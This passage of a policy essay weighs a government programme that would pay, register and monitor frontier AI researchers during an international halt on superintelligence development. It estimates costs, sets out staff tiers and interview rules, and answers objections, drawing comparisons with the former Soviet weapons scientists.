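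Much of this pay is in shares, whose value depends partly on whether investors believe the company will build better models. A halt could destroy much of a researcher's wealth in one day, even before any loss of salary. Russian scientists lost their savings to inflation, but they had not owned part of the weapons programme. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and employees with large shareholdings would have the same reason to do so.

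Private employers could also do much of the redirecting themselves. Scher notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models under an agreement. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) imagined OpenAI turning entirely to products, with auditors inside the company to confirm it. Arzamas-16 had no such business to fall back on. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs engineers to make its models cheaper to run, more reliable and easier to use, although some ways of reducing running costs would count as restricted research.

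Banks, drug companies and hospitals already hire machine-learning engineers, so many of these staff would find lawful work without any programme. That would make a programme cheaper, but it would also give secret projects a good cover story, as the diamond business gave Danilenko a plausible reason to be in Iran. An engineer at a small company that claims to build software for hospitals would look like thousands of others.

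The staff also come from many countries, and many hold visas tied to their jobs. A programme that paid only citizens would miss the foreigners, and one that paid only residents would stop paying engineers who went home when their visas expired. The simplest rule would be for the country where someone worked when the agreement was signed to pay them wherever they went next, as long as they continued to accept interviews. Governments might dislike sending money to foreigners abroad, but the alternative is to lose contact with them just when they have lost their jobs.

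### What a programme would cost

Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies $1 million a year, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, would cost a government or joint fund $5 billion a year. In a little over three months, the programme would spend more than the ISTC's funders had provided in total by 2011.

The sum is small compared with the industry's spending. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, and the programme would cost about 0.7 percent of that. Checking the chips might cost a similar amount. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial verification hardware for Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

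| People paid | Pay per person | Cost per year | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $1 million | $2 billion | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | $1 million | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | $1.5 million | $7.5 billion | 1.0% |
| 300 leading staff and 4,700 others | $5 million and $500,000 | $3.85 billion | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | $300,000 | $9 billion | 1.2% |

The smallest group, 2,000 people, is the upper end of the 1,000 to 2,000 that Scher counted in his talk, a few months before the draft agreement gave a figure of 5,000. The largest fits his later remark that tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure. Even if the planners' number is off by a factor of ten, the programme would cost much less than the data centres.

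However, governments cannot simply draw on the four companies' spending. A levy on new data centres would raise the money most directly, but companies would build fewer of them after a halt. If spending fell by half, the levy would have to double to about 1.4 percent to raise the same amount. The length of the halt matters more. At $5 billion a year, the programme would cost $25 billion over five years and $100 billion over twenty, unless people moved to other jobs and the payments shrank. Legislators who approved the programme during a crisis might not renew payments to millionaires in the tenth year if nothing had gone wrong by then.

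### Why pay might not be enough

In Ball and Gerber's survey, 25 percent of Russian scientists without a programme would consider working in countries such as Iran, compared with 12 percent of those with one. If AI staff were equally willing to do forbidden work, 1,250 out of 5,000 would consider it without a programme and 600 with one. Those 600 could staff three teams the size of the 199-person group credited for DeepSeek-V3.

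Those figures are only illustrative. AI researchers are richer than the Russians were, have more legal options and would be answering a different question. In Russia, willingness also rarely led to departure, with about one reported attempt to reach such a country for every 63 willing scientists. At that rate, the 1,250 would produce about 20 recruits and the 600 about ten.

Whether ten recruits matter depends on how many people a secret project needs. A project that needed 168 people, the number credited for Kimi K2, would have to recruit 3.4 percent of the 5,000. One that needed ten, because AI systems did most of the work, would have to recruit 0.2 percent. A general payment to everyone therefore achieves less as AI systems become able to do more of the research.

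Pay also does little to satisfy a researcher who misses frontier work, and $1 million a year may give him more free time. He could spend some of the money on chips, since the sixteen H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would cost about half of one year's payment.

### A plan, step by step

The United States and China could start a register of AI researchers long before they agree to halt anything. MIRI's outline of how states might reach an agreement begins with both countries tracking AI hardware, chips and research at home. Payroll records, access logs and lists of who received large amounts of compute would identify more people than published papers would. Companies might leave out their best staff to protect them from competitors, and a government planning a secret project would certainly leave out the people it wanted for it. Inspectors could look for people who appear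 in old papers, patents or conference programmes but not in the register, especially several who had worked on the same problem.

Officials would then sort people into tiers by how much they could contribute to a secret project. The top tier might contain a few hundred people who can lead a large training run or who remember which expensive experiments failed. The next would contain several thousand engineers, and the last would contain administrators and others who can reach a model's weights. Salary is a poor guide, since a well-paid manager may know less than the engineer who debugs the training code. The tiers would go out of date as methods changed. The first sign might be recruiters approaching people in the lower tiers, because recruiters have to know which skills they need. A leaked register would be very useful to them, probably more so than the files on Soviet experts that Sun Shine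 Industrial advertised in 1993.

**Permitted work.** The applied research that the draft agreement allows would suit many engineers, but two other kinds of work would make better use of frontier skills. One is verification. Scher says that several of his proposed methods, especially those for checking what chips are doing, need a lot of research before anyone can use them. People who have trained frontier models know best what a disguised training run would look like. Verification work would also teach them how to disguise one, so the top tier should probably do it only in mixed teams from both countries.

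Safety research is the other, and it may do more than keep people busy. In Gan's model, two countries keep cooperating only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the pause. Monitoring has to tighten as compute grows, and in his main example cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If both countries do matched safety research and can verify it, cooperation stays worthwhile for 25.5 months, because it is worth more and a breakout is less attractive. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but the mechanism gives governments a reason to fund this work apart from the researchers' welfare. The model also assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share of compute used for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Thousands of new safety researchers might therefore add much less than the first few hundred.

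Some permitted projects would drift into prohibited research. Article VIII bars governments from funding such research, so a careless grant could break the agreement. Outside testers could examine the projects' models for unexplained gains, a method Scher suggests. If a model built to read X-rays also became much better at writing software, the project would need a closer look.

**Compensation for lost shares.** If the average staff member held shares worth $4 million and a halt cut their value by three-quarters, the average loss would be $3 million. Replacing it for 5,000 people would cost $15 billion, as much as three years of the basic payments. A lump sum would be a mistake, because nobody could take it back from someone who later joined a secret project. Paying $600,000 a year for five years to each person who complied would cost the same and give them a reason to stay in touch. If many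 people resigned soon after the last instalment, planners would know that the instalments had kept them from leaving.

Better still, the fund could buy the shares. A researcher who still owned them would gain if the halt ended early, and might use his standing as an expert to argue for ending it. The political difficulty is that pension funds and ordinary investors would have lost money too, and would ask why only the engineers got theirs back.

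The cheapest form of monitoring would be a yearly interview and a declaration of current work. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. These statements are cheap and would not stop a competent liar, but a false one would require several people to lie at once. Barnett warns that tracking would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, and a yearly interview would not reveal what someone did in the evenings. Financial records might help with both problems. Scher mentions using them to detect hiring and chip rentals, and a visit would be justified if someone whose declared job needed no chips paid a large rental bill.

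A programme that pays people can impose both small and large penalties, while criminal law handles small ones badly. Officials could suspend a payment for a missed interview, end it for an undeclared job and prosecute only for forbidden research. If they treated honest mistakes as crimes, researchers would stop reporting them. Among thousands of people working close to forbidden research, some would make accidental discoveries every year. If none were reported, it would be more likely that staff were afraid to report them than that they had found nothing.

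Scher also lists sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. These would make researchers suspicious of every real offer, since any recruiter might be an undercover official. They would also make researchers wary of officials, who would need the researchers' help. It might be sensible to announce that stings could happen, use them rarely, and never run them through the staff who handle payments or interviews.

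MIRI's summary provides for a review conference every three years, but in Gan's example cooperation would fail well before the first one. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation only to month 31.8, still short of the conference at month 36, and doubling the cost would rule out cooperation from the start. A yearly review of the staff programme would therefore fit better, and it should count how many people had found careers that no longer depended on the payments.

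Deciding when to end the agreement would also be awkward because, as Finke points out, some groups might work to keep it in place even after AI development had become safe. Researchers whose income depended on the halt would be one such group, and governments would probably choose some of them for the expert council that advised on ending it. Council members should therefore receive a payment that does not depend on the council's advice. Planners also have to prepare for a country leaving. Under the draft agreement, it would give twelve months' notice, during which the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The text would need to say whether a paid team of researchers counts as part of that capacity.

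### Objections

Many people would object to paying AI researchers for having done dangerous work. The payments would go to some of the best-paid employees in the world, while other workers who had lost their jobs to AI got much less. The payments might also attract new people into frontier research, if students expected a generous settlement when the halt came.

If only people already employed on the day a government first announced the plan could qualify for payment, nobody could gain by joining later. Anyone who joined between the announcement and the halt would have dangerous skills but no payment, so officials would still need to register and interview them. A flat $1 million would raise a fairness problem, since it would be a pay cut for many senior researchers but a windfall for a junior engineer who earned $300,000. Paying each person a share of their former income, up to a limit,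 would avoid the windfall, though it would pay the most to those who had profited most. The money is easier to defend as wages for work the public needs, such as verification, than as compensation for lost income.

A secret project could also outbid the programme, since it would need only a few people. Offering ten researchers $50 million each would cost $500 million, which many governments could afford. Matching that offer for all 5,000 staff would cost $250 billion, about a third of the four companies' capital spending. The programme should instead pay researchers enough to live comfortably on lawful work, and rely on the risk of exposure to deter them from joining a secret project. A researcher who accepted $50 million from a secret employer would have trouble spending it without explaining where it came from.

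*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is a pause advocate's account of a conversation with a critic called antra, who thinks no pause could hold. Antra argues that the reward for cheating would be enormous and that AI, unlike most dangerous technologies, is useful in secret. A government gets little from a nuclear weapon that nobody knows about, but a hidden AI system could do research or run a business. Antra also argues that a threat of regulation would raise the black-market price of chips and scatter them. Antra thinks governments could control training for three or four years at most before someone cheated.

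Secret use does make AI harder to control than warheads. But the estimate of three or four years comes without any calculation, in what the writer describes as a casual conversation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* counters that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That reply works only under Plan A, where open projects continue to advance. Under a full halt, a slow secret project would eventually pass them. A government that chose a full halt would therefore need to watch its researchers more closely than one that chose a slowdown.

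Tracking researchers' jobs is hard to justify to people who have done nothing wrong, and the *If Anyone Builds It* version of the draft calls for tracking their whereabouts too. In his talk, Scher answered worries about freedom of movement by pointing to the methods the US government uses to stop soldiers and intelligence officers from defecting. Unlike most AI researchers, who signed up to write software, those people accepted the rules when they took the job.

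Payment could secure some of the missing consent. Researchers who took the money would agree to interviews and declarations, and those who refused it would face only the laws that apply to everyone. People planning to break the rules could refuse the money, although a refusal by someone in the top tier would interest investigators. Companies could also write the conditions into contracts now, so that new staff knew them before they joined. Scher and colleagues' draft does forbid governments to cancel whistleblowers' visas or restrict their movement, an important protection for foreign engineers whose right to stay depends on their employer.

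Some researchers may also continue out of conviction, because they believe that advanced AI will cure diseases or that the other side is cheating. Money would have little effect on them. Scher expects academics who continue for ideological reasons to make slow progress, if any. If only 2 percent of the 5,000 felt this way, that would still be 100 people. The best response is probably to let them argue their case openly before the body that reviews the limits, since people who think they can still win the argument have less reason to work in secret. For those who continue anyway, governments would have to rely on controlling chips.

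Researchers' own convictions can also support a halt. Scher and colleagues mention the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on their work with recombinant DNA, including a ban on some of the most dangerous experiments. Nobody had to pay them to stop, though they expected to resume most of the work under safer conditions. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar collective step for AI, in which researchers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and DeepSeek would pledge to walk out if a set condition was met. The proposal includes a survey that would ask researchers when their worry would lead them to act, not just whether they are worried.

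Planners of a restraint agreement could add questions to such a survey to learn how many researchers would stop willingly, how many would stop for pay and how many would look for a way to continue. The answers would be as unreliable as those the Russian scientists gave, and perhaps more so if respondents feared that their employers might see them. Even a small willing group would matter, because its members would notice a former colleague's sudden silence or a strange job offer sooner than any inspector. A programme that treated them as if they would stop only for pay might lose their help.
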